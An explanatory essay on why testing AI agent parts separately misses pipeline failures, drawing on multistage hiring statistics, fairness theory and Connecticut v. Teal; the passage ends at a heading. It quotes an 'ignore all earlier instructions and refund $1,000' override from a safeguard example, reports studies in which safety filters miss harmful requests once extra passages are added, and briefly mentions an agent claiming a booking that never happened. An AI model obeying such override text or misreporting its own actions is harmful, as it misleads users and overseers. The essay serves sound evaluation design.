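# Why component-level evaluations can miss failures of multistage AI agent pipelines

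## What a pipeline is and what a test of one part can show

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, such as booking a flight, repairing a program or settling a customer's complaint. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to act: a program that writes its prompts and runs the actions it proposes, tools that connect it to databases and payment systems, often a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that stop harmful or mistaken actions. Together these parts form a pipeline, in which each stage works on the previous stage's output. Developers and researchers often test the parts one at a time, but good results for every part don't show how the assembled system will behave.

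### A refund agent and its parts

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates its advice on safeguards with a customer who tells an agent to ignore all earlier instructions and refund $1,000 to his account. Two language-model checks, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules screen the message, and the agent can call the refund function only if the verdict is "safe".

Suppose an online shop runs a simpler agent of the same kind. Its base model is a general-purpose language model that the shop rents from an AI company. The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is the program that writes the model's prompts, splits its tasks and calls its tools. When a customer writes that two lamps from one order arrived broken, the scaffold splits the message into two claims and prompts the model to decide, for each claim, whether the shop's policy allows a refund and how large it should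 be. A payment tool sends the money, but a filter checks each payment first. The filter stops payments that look fraudulent and any payment above $100, which then waits for an employee.

A filter can be a fixed rule, like the $100 limit, or a judge, which is a language model that assesses another model's output or action. A configuration is one exact combination of model, scaffold, prompts, memory, tools and filters. If the shop rewrites a prompt or rents a newer model, it has a new configuration.

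### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component evaluation tests one part of a system alone, on inputs the tester chose. The shop might give its filter 2,000 invented payments, half of them fraudulent, and count the mistakes. An end-to-end evaluation tests the assembled system, from the user's request to the final effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's sample evaluation of a refund task therefore checks the records for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. It also checks some intermediate steps, including whether the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less.

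The boundary between the part and the whole depends on what the tester is comparing. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy with motor racing. A test bench compares engines under set loads, whereas a lap time reflects the car, driver, tires and strategy, so nobody can credit a faster lap to the engine alone. Similarly, a benchmark that runs several models inside one fixed scaffold compares the models, but only under that scaffold. A benchmark that lets each developer bring a scaffold compares complete agents. Both kinds of score are called "agent performance".

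Component tests are cheap and repeatable, and they show where a fault lies. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, engineers mostly at BMW and Amazon Web Services, report that tests of the whole agent from the user's side take time and money, are hard to automate, and reveal little about the cause of a failure. As in ordinary software testing, they replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, so that the rest of the system behaves the same way on every run. They then compare a recorded trace of the agent's steps with the expected steps. For the refund agent, the mock might answer "refund $80", and the test would check that the payment tool received $80 and the right order number. A wrong value would point to the scaffold, since the model took no part. Kohl and colleagues recommend many small tests of this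 sort, fewer tests of how parts interact, and a small number of whole-system tests.

Engineers who build commercial agents report similar experience. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) advise against measuring an agent mainly through conversations with a simulated customer. The agent and the simulated customer both vary from run to run, so the tests need larger samples and the failures are hard to attribute. They prefer to construct one moment of a conversation, add a single message and grade the result.

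Scores on separate skills also give some information about an agent's overall performance. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which a small set of non-agent test items predicted aggregate scores on agent benchmarks. That helps someone choose between models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one shop's agent will pay the wrong person. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied almost entirely on overall accuracy or success rates, so component tests are not overused in the research literature. A developer cannot tell from those overall scores what to repair.

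### Stages that remove cases and stages that transform them

Some stages of a pipeline either remove a case or pass it on unchanged, as the payment filter does with payments. Others transform the case. For example, the scaffold turns one message into two claims, and the model turns each claim into a proposed payment.

A stage that removes cases changes the mix that later stages receive. If the first filter catches all the crude frauds, the only frauds that reach the second filter are subtle ones. A stage that transforms cases can produce inputs that no tester wrote as test cases for the next stage. For example, the scaffold might pass on a claim without the customer's remark that the shop had already refunded the order.

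Hiring is a pipeline made up largely of hurdles, which are pass-or-fail stages that applicants reach only if they passed the earlier ones. Psychologists have studied such processes for decades. For example, *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) shows how to predict both the quality of the people hired and the unequal results for different groups. Much of the arithmetic also applies to filters on an agent.

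### Marginal, conditional and joint rates

Suppose the shop adds a second fraud filter after the first and tests both on the same 1,000 fraudulent payments. Each filter misses 100, so its marginal failure rate, meaning how often it fails on the test set regardless of what the other parts do, is 10%. The shop wants to know the joint failure rate, meaning how often both filters miss the same payment, because those are the payments that go out.

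The two marginal rates do not fix it. The 100 payments that the first filter missed may have nothing in common with the 100 that the second missed, or they may be the very same payments. What links the marginal rate to the joint rate is the conditional rate: how often a part fails on the cases that reach it from the earlier stages. For two filters in a row,

joint rate = (marginal rate of the first) × (conditional rate of the second).

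| How the misses relate | Second filter's misses among the 100 frauds that reach it | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| No payment in common | 0 (conditional rate 0%) | 0% |
| Independent | 10 (conditional rate 10%) | 1% |
| The same payments | 100 (conditional rate 100%) | 10% |

So multiplying 10% by 10% to get 1% is correct only in the middle row, where a miss by the first filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second.

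For any two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on the same population of cases, the joint rate lies between two bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper bound holds because two filters cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. The lower bound is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one filter misses 70% of frauds and the other misses 60%, the total is 130%, so at least 30% of frauds must get past both. Filters good enough to deploy have small miss rates that add up to less than 100%, so their lower bound is zero. The individual miss rates alone allow no narrower range, because each extreme occurs under some pattern of overlap between the misses.

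Adding filters makes the problem worse in one respect, because it lowers the calculated joint miss rate without lowering the worst case. With three filters that each miss 10%, assuming independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate for two filters, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Independence is also a poor default assumption because the same cases can be hard for both filters. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 frauds are crude and 400 are subtle, and each filter catches every crude one but misses 100 of the subtle ones. Each marginal miss rate is still 10%. Even if the filters' misses among the subtle frauds are unrelated, the second filter misses a quarter of the 100 that reach it, or 25. The joint miss rate is then 2.5%, two and a half times the product of the marginal rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a real stack of defenses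 in which every measurable pair tended to fail together.

A similar rule applies to stages that must all succeed. If the scaffold splits 95% of requests correctly, the model decides 95% correctly and the payment tool executes 95% correctly, then all three succeed on between 85% and 95% of requests, and on about 86% if their errors are independent. That range is narrower, but it depends on the strong assumption that each stage performs as well on the previous stage's output as it did on the tester's inputs.

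### Four things a test of one part leaves open

A component evaluation does not establish which inputs will reach the part, whether its errors coincide with those of other parts, what later stages do with its output, or what new behavior the combination allows.

That assumption often fails for the inputs. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models that serve as safety filters on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages, as an agent that looks things up might present them. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for the least stable filter. About 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Some of this imbalance is expected, because a filter that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts to lose, but each of these changes still lets a harmful request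 through. A single added passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

Length by itself seems to affect how well some filters work. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that across 15 filters, the share of unsafe text detected fell steadily as the text grew longer, while accuracy on safe text stayed flat. A shop that tested its fraud filter on one-line claims therefore knows little about how the filter handles a claim at the end of a forty-message dispute. Shazal and Koen observed the same weakness in tests of whole agents. Most of the test suites they encountered started largely from a clean conversation, and if a failure appears only after a messy history, such a test passes on every configuration.

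Whether errors coincide is again a question about the joint rate, and it is the easiest of the four to settle. The shop has to run both filters on the same cases and record both verdicts for each case. It can't calculate the joint rate from the averages in two separate test reports, however large the tests were.

Seemingly minor implementation details affect what happens to a part's output later in the pipeline. Zhu and colleagues point out that the rules for parsing a model's output determine which attempted tool calls count as valid, and other rules determine whether the system repairs an invalid call, tries again or reports an error. The same attempted refund can therefore go through in one configuration and fail in another. Errors that get through become inputs to the next stage. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do academic research, measures the effect of these errors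 by running later stages in two modes. In isolated mode, a stage receives the known correct result of the previous step, and in end-to-end mode it receives the previous stage's actual output. The drop in a stage's score from isolated to end-to-end mode shows how much upstream mistakes affect it.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that agents competent in the separate skills do not reliably succeed at the whole task. Their starkest example is a 2024 test of travel planning, in which GPT-4 produced a plan that satisfied all the constraints only 0.6% of the time, though it satisfied single constraints, such as the budget, far more often. Later systems with a formal checker attached reached about 65%, so the 0.6% figure is no guide to current models, but the distinction between meeting each requirement and meeting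 all of them together still applies.

The refund agent can also fail when every part works correctly. Each broken lamp cost $80. The scaffold correctly makes two claims out of one message, the model correctly approves both, the payment tool pays $80 twice, and the filter correctly finds that neither payment exceeds $100. The customer receives $160 without any employee reviewing it. This is an interaction failure, which occurs only when parts are combined. A test of the filter could not have revealed it, because the filter does what its specification requires. Shazal and Koen recommend enforcing limits on the state that would result from an action instead of on each request. In this case, the limit would apply to the total refunded on the order.

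Interaction failures can occur even when no money or attacker is involved. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that when four defenses for an agent's memory were wrapped around one another, a component that ranks search results lost its access to the memory and failed on every question. The problem was noticed because the program crashed. A silent failure could have passed for a valid result, according to the paper.

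A component that fails its own test can also be part of a system that works. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that in decision systems such as job advertising, fair components can make an unfair system, and components that look unfair alone can make a fair one. They concluded that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough to judge the system either fair or unfair. Similarly, a base model that proposes refunds ten times too large would fail if tested alone, but the pipeline might never overpay anyone if its scaffold takes the amount from the shop's order records.

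## Fairness at each hurdle and fairness of the whole selection process

Employers had to choose between evaluating each step of a process and evaluating the whole long before AI agents existed. A large employer typically screens applicants through several hurdles and may have to show that the process doesn't exclude one racial group or one sex. It can compare the groups at each hurdle or once at the end. Either comparison can show no problem while the other shows a serious one.

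### The four-fifths rule and the multiplication of ratios

The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a process that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.74. This process fails the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). It could still be legal, depending largely on whether the test measures something the job requires.

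The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, put the rule into its guidelines in the 1970s as a warning sign for investigators. Raghavan and Kim stress that it is not a legal rule. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, trace the rule to an advisory committee that doubted whether many enforcement staff could follow statistical tests. The EEOC adopted it without formally studying how it behaved.

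In a process with several hurdles, an employer can work out a ratio for each stage, counting only the people who reached it, and a cumulative ratio for everything up to that point. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates at the successive stages, so the cumulative ratio is the product of the stage ratios:

cumulative ratio = (ratio at stage 1) × (ratio at stage 2) × … × (ratio at the last stage).

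Suppose 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants pass a written test. Of those who pass, 40% of the white applicants and 34% of the Black applicants get through an interview. The ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.85 at both stages, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Overall, however, the employer selects 24% of the white applicants and about 17.3% of the Black applicants. That ratio is about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), so the process as a whole fails the rule.

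The more stages there are, the less a check at each one guarantees about the whole process. If every stage just meets the 0.8 threshold, the cumulative ratio is 0.64 after two stages and 0.51 after three. To guarantee a cumulative ratio of 0.8 after three stages, an employer using the same threshold at each stage would have to set it at about 0.93.

### Equal pass rates and unequal overlap

Multiplying the stages' ratios works only if each ratio is measured on the people who reached that stage. A company that sells a hiring test has more likely tried it on a full range of applicants. Its figures are then marginal rates, which can hide much larger problems than two ratios of 0.85 produce.

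Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 applicants takes two tests. Exactly half of each group passes each test, so the ratio of the groups' pass rates is a perfect 1 on both tests. In group A, the same 50 people pass both tests. In group B, passing one test is independent of passing the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first test | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Pass the second test when everyone takes it | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
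| Pass the second test among those who passed the first | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Selected | 50% | 25% |

The whole process has a ratio of 0.5. This could happen if half of group A had taken a course that prepares people for both tests, while the members of group B had prepared for each test separately. Two tests that each pass half of a group can together select anywhere from none of it to half of it, by the bounds on joint rates. The process can therefore have any ratio even when both tests have perfect ratios.

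The refund agent could treat customers unequally in the same way. Suppose each of its two filters wrongly holds up 10% of honest claims, from new and returning customers alike. If both filters hold up the same claims from returning customers but different claims from new ones, 10% of honest returning customers will wait for an employee, compared with 20% of honest new customers.

An organization can calculate the conditional rates only if it records who reached each stage and who dropped out there, and some organizations don't. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits the seven-stage pipeline that Barcelona's public employment agency uses to match job seekers to vacancies. An analyst chooses search keywords, a platform returns filtered profiles, and the analyst draws up a shortlist for the employer. The agency keeps no record of the keywords or of the people whom the search excluded, so it can't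 tell whether the profiles it sees are representative of the eligible candidates. Checking the shortlist later can't recover that information.

### Three ordinary hiring tests in a row

De Corte and colleagues developed an analytical method for multistage selection in which the groups differ in their average scores and the tests correlate with one another. Its inputs are how well each test predicts job performance, how strongly the tests correlate, how far apart the groups' averages are, and how large each group is. It assumes that scores in every group follow a multivariate normal distribution, with the same spread and correlations but different averages. The method finds the cutoff score that gives the intended pass rate at each stage, then calculates what share of each group clears every cutoff up to that point. It handles more than two stages, and its results don't vary from run to run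 as those of earlier researchers' random simulations did.

Their main example has an applicant pool that is 70% white, 20% Black and 10% Asian. The employer first scores a questionnaire about applicants' background and experience and keeps the top 60%. It then ranks the remaining applicants on a weighted mix of a cognitive ability test and a measure of conscientiousness, and keeps the top half. Finally, it gives a structured interview, in which all candidates answer the same questions, and hires a third of them, or 10% of the original pool. The test characteristics come from earlier meta-analyses, so the example represents typical tests rather than any particular employer.

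| Stage | Share of the pool remaining | Black–white ratio at this stage | Cumulative Black–white ratio | Asian–white ratio at this stage | Cumulative Asian–white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background questionnaire | 60% | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Cognitive ability and conscientiousness | 30% | 0.432 | 0.344 | 1.137 | 0.977 |
| Structured interview | 10% | 0.930 | 0.320 | 0.854 | 0.834 |

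Black applicants end up about a third as likely as white applicants to get a job. Most of this gap arises at the second stage, because the average Black–white difference on the cognitive test is a full standard deviation. An auditor who looked only at the interview would find a ratio of 0.930 and no cause for concern. Stages can also offset each other. For Asian applicants, the second stage almost cancels out the effect of the first.

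The interview looks fairer than it would if the employer used it alone. In the full applicant pool, Black applicants' interview scores average 0.23 standard deviations below white applicants' scores. Among applicants who pass the first two stages, the gap is 0.063. To clear the cognitive cutoff, Black applicants had to score further above their own group's average than white applicants did. Because interview scores correlate with cognitive scores, the Black applicants who passed also tend to interview unusually well for their group. Under the method's assumptions, if the whole pool took the same interview and a third passed, the ratio would be about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

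Earlier selection can even reverse a difference between groups. Black applicants initially score 0.09 standard deviations below white applicants on conscientiousness, but those who remain after the second stage score 0.275 standard deviations above the remaining white applicants. That stage adds the cognitive and conscientiousness scores together, so a candidate with a lower cognitive score needs a higher conscientiousness score to stay in. A test's fairness and its apparent ability to predict job performance therefore depend on who is left to take it.

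### Which test should come first

De Corte and colleagues found that an employer who cares about minority hiring usually does better by giving the test with the largest group difference first. They compared a cognitive test, which has the larger group difference, with a structured interview that predicts task performance equally well, in a pool that is 80% white and 20% Black. If 45% of the people who take each test pass it, the Black–white ratio is 0.310 when the cognitive test comes first and 0.265 when the interview does. The predicted performance of the people hired is almost the same in both orders. For 1,000 applicants, testing costs about $80,000 with the cognitive test first and $116,000 with the interview first, because the interview costs more per person.

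This again happens because earlier selection changes later gaps. Putting the cognitive test first shrinks the gap on the interview from 0.230 to 0.057, while putting the interview first shrinks the gap on the cognitive test only from 1.000 to 0.963. A cutoff on a test with a large group difference makes the surviving groups much more alike on whatever correlates with that test. When the two tests don't correlate, the advantage disappears at equal pass rates.

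De Corte and colleagues add another limit to the rule by recommending the cognitive test first only if it is no stricter than the interview. When the first stage passes a third of applicants and the second passes two-thirds, putting the cognitive test first gives a ratio of 0.251, and putting the interview first gives 0.332. But this comparison changes strictness as well as order, because whichever test goes first is also the stricter one. In some of their three-stage scenarios, each test keeps its own pass rate when the order changes. In both such pairs where the two tests differ in strictness, putting the cognitive test first gives the better ratio (0.431 against 0.381, and 0.330 against 0.301). So part of the apparent effect of order comes from how strict each test is.

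According to De Corte and colleagues, a 1996 simulation study of two-stage selection by Sackett and Roth found that using the test with the larger group difference first does not necessarily raise minority hiring. It also found that employers hire better performers when they combine all the scores collected so far than when they use only the newest one. De Corte and colleagues warn against general rules of thumb. None of their 22 scenarios reached a ratio of 0.8 in any order, and the highest was 0.456.

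They also tested how far the results depend on the inputs by varying the correlations and group differences at random in 10,000 repetitions, within the range that earlier research makes plausible. For one three-stage process, the ratio fell between 0.195 and 0.510 in 90% of the repetitions. Yet that process did better than the same process with the interview and the cognitive test swapped in 99.8% of them. A calculation from the properties of the parts can therefore be good enough to choose between two designs even if it predicts poorly the ratio that one employer will get.

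### How far a low ratio can be chance

Measuring the finished process directly also has a weakness, because few people reach the end and a single decision can change the result. Suppose an employer hires 20 people from 200 applicants, 24 of whom belong to a minority group. If it hires two of the 24, their selection rate is 8.3%, against 10.2% for everyone else, and the ratio of 0.81 passes. If it hires only one of them and gives the other job to someone else, the ratio drops to 0.39, which looks like gross discrimination.

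Roth and colleagues measured how often such accidents happen. They simulated two-hurdle hiring for pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants, and gave the majority and minority groups the same distribution of ability. With 200 applicants, 12% of them minority applicants, the four-fifths rule still signaled adverse impact in 10% to 35% of the simulated processes when the tests passed 30% or 10% of candidates. Adding a statistical significance test removed many of these false alarms.

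They then set the differences between the groups to match those that earlier research had found in practice. An employer who used a cognitive test followed by a structured interview would violate the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Significance tests reduced that figure only somewhat. An employer can't determine from a low ratio alone whether chance, a real difference in scores or an unfair procedure caused it.

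Small numbers make the later stages especially hard to judge. If 200 people, 40 of them Black, went through the three-stage process of De Corte and colleagues, about five Black applicants would reach the interview and one or two would be hired. That is too few people to estimate the interview's ratio of 0.930. The employer would have to pool many rounds of hiring, or reason from what it knows about the tests, as De Corte and colleagues do.

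### When fairness at each stage does carry over

Computer scientists later asked under what conditions a process made of fair stages must be fair. Their answers depend on how exactly they define a fair stage. The simplest definition, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates in both groups, which amounts to an adverse impact ratio of 1. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates only among qualified people.

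*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proved that every locally fair process is also globally fair. A process is locally fair if both groups have the same pass rate at every stage, among the people who reached it. It is globally fair if both groups have the same selection rate at the end. Local fairness guarantees global fairness because the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is exactly 1 at every stage, and these ratios multiply to 1. The result also holds for equal opportunity, as long as every stage uses the same definition of a qualified person.

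The theorem of Emelianov and colleagues requires exactly equal pass rates among the people who reached each stage. Ratios of 0.85 at each stage don't guarantee a ratio of 0.85 overall. The two tests that each passed half of everyone also fail the condition, because the second test passes 100% of the people who reached it from group A and 50% of those from group B. The theorem therefore doesn't support a vendor who has shown equal pass rates only on a general sample.

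Local fairness can also make selection less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the people selected turn out to be good choices. Emelianov and colleagues calculated the most precise possible two-stage selections on three standard datasets. The best process that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as the best process that had to be fair at each stage. A process that had to be fair only at the end could be highly unfair to one group at the first stage and make up for it at the second. Local fairness generally reduced precision less when the selector could see people's group membership from the start. These calculations assume that the selector knows exactly how every feature relates to quality, which no real employer does.

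Bower, Strauss and colleagues had already examined what happens when the stages use different definitions of a qualified person. In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower, Strauss and colleagues study an approximate form of equal opportunity. It lets a selector favor the minority to correct a known bias, by requiring that qualified minority applicants have at least (1 + ε) times the majority's chance. If the interview stage satisfies this with a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring stage with 1 + δ, the process satisfies it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The proof is the same multiplication as before, applied only to qualified people:

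P(hired) = P(interviewed) × P(hired, given an interview).

In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and the groups are equally qualified. If each minority applicant has three times a majority applicant's chance of an interview, 15 majority and 5 minority applicants get interviews, and on average 1.5 and 0.5 of them get jobs. If the employer instead gives everyone the same chance of an interview but triples minority interviewees' chance of being hired relative to majority interviewees', 18 and 2 get interviews, but the average numbers hired are again 1.5 and 0.5, so the correction has the same average effect on hiring at either stage.

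The proof requires the interview stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job. In practice, whoever chooses the interviewees may judge them by their résumés. Suppose the majority and the minority each have 100 people who could do the job well. In the majority, 90 of them have a good résumé, but only 45 do in the minority, where fewer people have had advice on writing one. The first stage interviews everyone with a good résumé, so it is perfectly fair to people with good résumés. The second hires every capable person it interviews, so it is perfectly fair to the capable people who reach it. Yet a capable person has a 90% chance of being hired in the majority and only a 45% chance in the minority.

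A later stage can't always repair this. As Bower and colleagues point out, if only one or two minority applicants get interviews, the employer can hire at most those one or two. Similarly, if an early filter in an agent pipeline wrongly discards a claim, no later judge can approve it.

### Stages that compare people with whoever else remains

So far each person's result has depended only on that person's own scores, but many selection stages compare the people who are left, as when a manager promotes the best performer on a team. Dwork and Ilvento had shown that fairness declines only gradually when a person goes through one fair decision after another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proved that no such limit holds for comparative stages, and that even two of them can produce arbitrarily large unfairness.

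They use a standard called individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. It uses a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and the difference in their chances may not exceed that number. For instance, if the qualifications of two team members differ by 0.1, their chances of promotion may differ by at most ten percentage points.

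Suppose a company has four applicants. Ann, Bea and Carl each have a qualification score of 0.8, and Dan has 0.2. The company puts them in two fixed teams, Ann with Bea and Carl with Dan, and flips a coin to decide which team to hire. Later it promotes one member of that team, favoring the better-qualified member as strongly as individual fairness allows.

| Applicant | Qualification | Chance of being hired | Chance of promotion once hired | Chance of being hired and promoted |
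|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Bea | 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Carl | 0.8 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The hiring stage is fair, because everyone has the same chance. The promotion stage is fair within each team, because the 60-percentage-point difference between Carl's and Dan's chances of promotion matches the 0.6 difference in their qualifications. Yet Carl is far more likely than Ann to end up promoted, although they are equally qualified. If the company instead paid each team a bonus based on its average qualification, Ann would do better than Carl, because her team averages 0.8 and his averages 0.5. So whether Ann or Carl loses out depends on a pay rule that a manager might choose long after hiring.

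The obvious audits miss the problem with the promotions. The chances of being hired are equal, promotions within each team respect the differences in qualification, and the average chance of promotion is 50% on both teams. An auditor can see the problem only by comparing Ann with Carl, who are never on the same team.

An audit of the teams' average qualifications would detect the difference between these two teams, but a company could defeat that audit too. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who pairs each minority member of a team with a slightly better-qualified majority member. Even if every team has the same average, minority members will almost never be the best candidate for promotion. A company with good intentions can produce similar results. If it puts talented minority employees together so that they can support one another, they compete with each other for promotions. If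 it spreads them out so that each stands out, they end up on weaker teams and may receive smaller team bonuses.

An end-to-end evaluation would catch most of this, but Dwork and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on it alone. The designer of any one stage can't learn from it what to change. It also makes the stages dependent on one another, so a company would have to evaluate everything again whenever it changed its pay policy. And the result depends on what the evaluator measures. Suppose every job offer states the chance of a later promotion. Danielle's offer always states 70%, while Charlie has a 70% chance of an offer that states 100% and a 30% chance of one that states 0%. Their average chance of promotion is the same, but only Charlie knows from the offer whether a promotion will follow.

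Their remedy is to design the first stage so that similar people are likely to get similar teammates. If the employer drew two of the four applicants at random, Ann, Bea and Carl would all have the same chance of a strong or a weak teammate, and so equal prospects under any later rule that depends only on the team's qualifications. The designer of the first stage needs to know roughly how later rules may treat different teams, but not which rule the company will eventually choose. The same applies to an agent pipeline in which a judge picks the best of several drafts, because a draft's chance of selection depends on which other drafts reach the judge.

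### Connecticut v. Teal

The opposite case, in which one stage disadvantages a group and the whole process favors it, reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, candidates first had to pass a written exam. All four failed and sued the state, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

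More than a year after they sued, and about a month before the trial, the state chose its new supervisors from the people who had passed. It considered past performance, recommendations and seniority, and then applied what an appeals court called an affirmative-action program, though the state disputed that description.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the examination | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
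| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the examination | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The examination failed the four-fifths rule, but the second stage more than offset the disparity. The state argued that the result of the whole process, the "bottom line", was a complete defense. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state five to four.

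Justice William Brennan's majority opinion rested on the wording of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits practices that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. Brennan read this as protecting each person at each barrier. A Black candidate who failed an irrelevant examination lost the opportunity to compete, and the later promotion of other Black candidates did not make up for that loss. The state could still try to justify the examination by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

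Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, accepted that the law aims to protect individuals but objected to the way the plaintiffs had proved their case. They had no evidence of intentional discrimination and relied on group statistics from one stage, so Powell thought the state was entitled to answer with group statistics from the whole process. He warned that employers might drop tests or hire by quota. He also noted that an employer could avoid the ruling by counting the examination score as one factor in a single overall decision instead of using the examination as a hurdle. Only the final result would then matter, and the employer could promote far fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had without being liable.

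The two opinions agree on the arithmetic but differ over which question matters. The overall ratio of 1.70 shows that Black candidates as a group did not have a worse chance of promotion. It cannot show whether an irrelevant test denied anyone a fair chance, because it combines the 22 Black candidates who failed with the 11 who later won promotion. The timing also weakens the bottom line as evidence about the examination, since the state made the promotions when it already knew it faced a trial. An evaluator who had measured only the outcome of the whole process would have found no problem, so end-to-end tests can miss a faulty component, just as component tests can miss a failure of the whole process.

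Under the federal guidelines, agencies would not normally act against a single component if the total process showed no adverse impact, but the Court treated this as an enforcement policy and not as a statement of the law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*), and a proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act itself still protect workers, including those rejected by an AI screening tool.

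## Validity measured on those who passed an earlier stage

An employer who has to justify an exam like Connecticut's commonly tries to establish its criterion-related validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predict performance perfectly, and a correlation near 0 would mean that they barely help predict it. But employers usually observe job performance only for the people they hired, and they hired those people partly for their scores. Validity measured on this group tends to be lower than validity in the whole applicant pool, and the employer needs to know the whole-pool validity before testing the next pool.

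### How selection lowers a correlation

Range restriction is the distortion of a test's measured validity when a study includes only people who passed an earlier selection. Suppose a firm hires the top half of its applicants on a test. The scores of those hired vary less than the scores of all applicants, but everything else that affects their work, such as motivation or the quality of their manager, varies as much as before. Differences in scores therefore explain less of the differences in performance among those hired.

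In the simplest case, direct range restriction, the employer selected people on the very test under study. The measured validity is then

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²),

where R is the validity in the whole pool, r is the validity among the people selected, and u is the standard deviation of their test scores divided by the standard deviation in the pool. If performance in the pool has a variance of 1, then R²u² is the part of the variance that scores still explain after selection, and 1 − R² is the part they never explained.

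With R = 0.5 and u = 0.6, r is 0.30 / √0.84, or about 0.33. The test explains 25% of the variance in performance in the pool but only 11% among the people hired. Keeping the top half of a normally distributed pool, which isn't extreme selection, gives a u of about 0.6. If the firm keeps only the top tenth, u falls to about 0.41 and r to about 0.23.

An employer who knows r and u can reverse the formula to estimate R:

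R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²), where U = 1/u.

Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* gives two conditions for this correction. Performance must increase linearly with the test score, with equal scatter at every score, and the employer must have selected on the test alone.

Employers often select on something else that correlates with the test, which makes the restriction indirect. Suppose applicants must pass an exam (z) before an interview (x), and the employer wants to know how well the interview predicts performance (y). Selection on the exam changes the interview's validity to

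r = (Rxy − kRxzRyz) / √((1 − kRxz²)(1 − kRyz²)), where k = 1 − u²

and u is the ratio of standard deviations for exam scores. If all three correlations are 0.5 in the pool and u is 0.6, the interview's validity falls from 0.50 to 0.40. An analyst who wrongly applied the direct correction to the interview, using the slightly reduced spread of interview scores, would recover only 0.43.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, argue that researchers who pooled the results of many studies had routinely made this mistake. By their estimate, earlier work had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, conclude that researchers had systematically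 overcorrected, and that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than previously thought. The disagreement is largely about how restricted the original samples were. If nobody recorded the spread of scores in the applicant pool, researchers have to guess u, and any error in the guess carries over into the corrected validity.

### Validity after two hurdles

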